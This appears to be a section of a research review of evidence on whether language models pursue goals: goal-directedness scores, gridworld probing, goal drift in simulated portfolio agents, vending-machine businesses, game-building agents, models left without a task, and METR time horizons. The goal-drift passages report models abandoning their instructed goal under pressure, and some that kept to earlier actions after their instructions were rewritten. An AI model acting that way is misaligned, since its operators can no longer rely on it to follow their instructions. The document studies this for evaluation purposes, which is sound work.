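The evidence on whether a goal predicts what language models do is better than it was. A model may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it does not fully use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured the two separately. They define goal-directedness as

GD = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

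so a model that fully uses its abilities scores 1 and one that does no better than chance scores 0. Suppose a model has to build a tall tower from two blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, a model with its measuring skill should reach 17 cm, and it actually reaches 16.5 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.5 / 2, or 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it does as well as its poor measurements allow.

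Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in a simulated world with three to five blocks, running each task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height. A single measurement of an 8 cm block was therefore typically off by 0.8 cm, and averaging four measurements halved that error. The researchers first asked each model to estimate a block's height. They then simulated the towers that a builder with the same errors would choose and compared them with the towers the model built.

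Most models scored below 1, the score for full goal-directedness. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped but did not close the gap. The two best models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, came close to full goal-directedness. They scored very high even on a task in which a fifth of their moves were replaced with random ones and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes interrupted them.

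These results support a rating of "partly met" for the criterion that a goal predicts the system's choices, with some reservations. The newest models tested date from early 2025, and Everitt and colleagues left out models that reason at length because those often invented the environment's replies. They also tested only for the goal given in the prompt. A model whose training rewarded short answers may take too few measurements because it is pursuing brevity, so a low score does not show that it has no goals. The test also does not show where a goal came from or whether the model could learn a better way to reach it.

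In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internals as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids of different sizes. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference. When it needed a key to open a door on the way, it succeeded in all 100 attempts.

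The researchers then removed the door and left the key, which now had no use. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of attempts, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. Even so, about 97 per cent of its moves were the best available. The goal of reaching the square therefore predicts the model's behaviour very well, but it does not explain the model's tendency to move toward an object that looks like something to collect.

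Arghal and colleagues also trained small programs to read the network's internal activity. These programs recovered a rough map showing the positions of the model and the goal, as well as several of the moves the model was about to make. The model's moves broadly agreed with this map. Most defenders of the standard theory of action require an agent to have internal states that represent the world, so the finding is relevant to that theory. It does not settle whether the model meets the requirement, because the information researchers can read from a network may not be what produces its actions.

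### Keeping a goal

A system can pursue a goal well for ten minutes but stop pursuing it by the end of the day, which researchers call goal drift. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for it by having language models manage a simulated share portfolio. Each model had standing instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received news stories and emails that pushed it toward the other goal but contained no order to switch.

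The drift score compares a run under pressure with a run without it. If a model puts 80 per cent of its budget into shares that serve its goal without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, its score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. Averaged over 20 runs, all four models drifted. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for low emissions. Telling the model to ignore everything except the goal reduced drift considerably. With those instructions, the best performer, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes).

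Newer models resist this pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models up to GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only the oldest, GPT-4o-mini, drifted much. When the newer models took over runs in which GPT-4o-mini had already drifted, several kept drifting even though they could still read the original instructions. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal.

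A long-running agent goes through a similar handover whenever a new run starts from saved records or a company replaces the model. The goals it then pursues depend on the record of what came before as well as on its instructions and weights. The table therefore lists the criterion that plans settle later choices as only "partly met", because a plan does little to settle them if a misleading record can outweigh it.

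Keeping to a goal is not always a sign of commitment either. In another of Menon and colleagues' tests, a model pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its original instructions to demand low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept seeking profit. They may have been copying the pattern of their earlier actions rather than holding to a goal of their own. Arike and colleagues found that such copying grows stronger as the record of actions gets longer.

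Some apparent drift comes from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal only after the researchers explicitly stated that the whole budget, including shares it already held, had to serve that goal. Drift is even harder to tell from sensible adaptation outside a simulation. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) finds no general test for the difference.

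These studies help show whether one goal fits a system's behavior over a whole run. They do not test the causal definition, because the researchers changed what the models read, not what the models' actions would lead to. They also do not show whether a system learns, since it may keep a goal for a year without getting any better at reaching it.

### Running a business for months

Simulated businesses test goal pursuit over much longer runs, in which the system faces the consequences of its early decisions. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a language model operates a vending machine. It emails suppliers, looks up products and checks its balance, and it instructs a second program to stock the machine and set prices. A run can exceed 20 million tokens.

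*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, reports that capable models made a profit in most runs of Vending-Bench, but that every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" and rarely recovered. Because every model had such runs, one profitable run is poor evidence that a goal will predict what the same system does in the next. The meltdowns showed no clear connection with the model's input filling up, so a lack of room for memories does not seem to explain them. A sequel, Vending-Bench 2, extends the business to a full year and, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), adds suppliers that work against the agent.

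Shi and colleagues' AutoVend is newer and larger. One agent manages 20 machines for 180 simulated days, starting with 40,000 yuan and a catalogue of 1,372 products. Stock arrives three days after the agent orders it. Sending someone to refill a machine costs 35 yuan, and each machine costs 4 yuan a day in rent. An agent that did nothing would therefore pay 14,400 yuan in rent, more than a third of its starting money.

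The agent in this business observes many effects of its actions, such as sales, bills and expired goods, but some important ones are hidden from it. When a shelf is empty, customers leave without buying, and the simulator does not report how many. An agent that stocks too little can see that its sales are low, but it must infer whether the product is unpopular or was out of stock.

The agent does not know the demand at the start, so it has to learn from its results to do well. Shi and colleagues tested five models from 2026, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Four of the five did worse than a program that managed stock by fixed rules. In the recorded runs, agents attempted infeasible actions, tied up money in stock, and failed to turn feedback into better policies. All five could write lessons in a notebook that lasted the whole run. Their difficulties suggest that having a place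 to store lessons is not enough for effective learning, though an agent that learns poorly may still be learning something.

The success of the fixed rules also shows that a business score does not measure agency. The rule-based program made more money than four of the language models, but that does not seem to make it more of an agent than they were. A model that loses money may be pursuing profit steadily but misjudging demand. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* similarly argues that tests of AI agents in general confuse agency with intelligence.

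Agents looked better at keeping to a goal in a test with a fixed end product. *3D GameDev Arena* (Bai, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents written specifications for 108 video games and an empty folder for each. A typical build took 2.6 to 7.9 hours, depending on the system, and the longest run called the model 14,407 times. According to the development logs, the agents rarely lost track of the goal, but the best of the four systems scored 64.7 out of 100, meeting less than two-thirds of the requirements.

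Here too, therefore, an agent can keep a goal without achieving it. The game-building agents may stay on course better than the vending agents partly because they can consult the specification throughout and see whether the game runs, whereas a vending agent has to infer from weeks of sales what to change. Each game also starts from an empty folder, so success at one does not show whether the system learned from the last.

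### When nobody sets a task

All these tests give the system a goal. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil's account also requires an agent to form its own goals. There is little evidence on whether present systems do this, but *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) provides some. Szeider ran six models three times each with a lasting memory and the message "You have no external task and can do what you want." Each run had ten cycles, and the model's closing note from one cycle became part of its input for the next.

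In seven of the 18 runs, the model gave itself a project and worked on it over several cycles. In one run, OpenAI's o3 began by outlining how ant colonies behave. It then devised a search method in which simulated ants leave warnings as well as trails, analysed it mathematically, wrote code to test it and found four errors in the code. In four runs the model tried experiments on its own behaviour, and in the other seven it mostly wrote philosophy about its own nature.

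In the o3 run, the model seems to have formed a new goal from its earlier work, since the idea of warnings came from studying how the original ant methods fail. But the models had more of a task than the message suggests. The same instructions described each one as an agent "designed for continuous exploration" and told it to choose what to explore. Some models each behaved similarly across their three runs, which Szeider takes as a sign of stable tendencies. But he set most of the models to nearly always pick the most likely next word, which makes similar runs less surprising.

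Szeider attributes the patterns to training data and design. This doesn't disqualify the goals, just as breeding doesn't disqualify a sheepdog's urge to herd. A greater weakness in the evidence is that the models' actions had almost no consequences. The models could write to memory and send messages to an operator, but o3 could not run its code. The study therefore provides evidence about whether a system can set itself a project and stick to it for a while, but very little about whether the consequences of its actions shape its goals. The table lists the result as "disputed" for this reason.

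### What METR's time horizon measures

The best-known measure of how well AI systems handle long tasks comes from METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and estimates the length of task that an AI system has a 50 per cent chance of completing. If a system succeeds on half the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, its 50 per cent time horizon is two hours.

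In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running chart of results, with an estimated time horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything above 16 hours, so the estimate has no dependable upper limit. In June, METR published figures for a later model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but described them as not robust.

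The 16 hours refer to human working time, not to how long the system spends on the task, which may be much less, or how long someone could safely leave it unsupervised. Zhu and Cai point out that the tasks are cleaner than most real work and that many uses need a success rate far above 50 per cent. A system with a 50 per cent chance of completing each of five independent tasks completes all five only about 3 per cent of the time.

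A long horizon is evidence that a system can carry a given goal through many steps, so it bears somewhat on whether a goal predicts the system's choices. Unlike Everitt and colleagues' measure, it does not separate ability from goal-directedness. It also cannot show learning in use, because METR scores each attempt at a task separately, and a system that keeps nothing from one task to the next can do well on all of them. Nor does it measure how long a system runs. A payroll program may run unattended for ten years and still be unable to do any of METR's tasks, while a model with a horizon of 16 hours may stop after one task and retain nothing from it.
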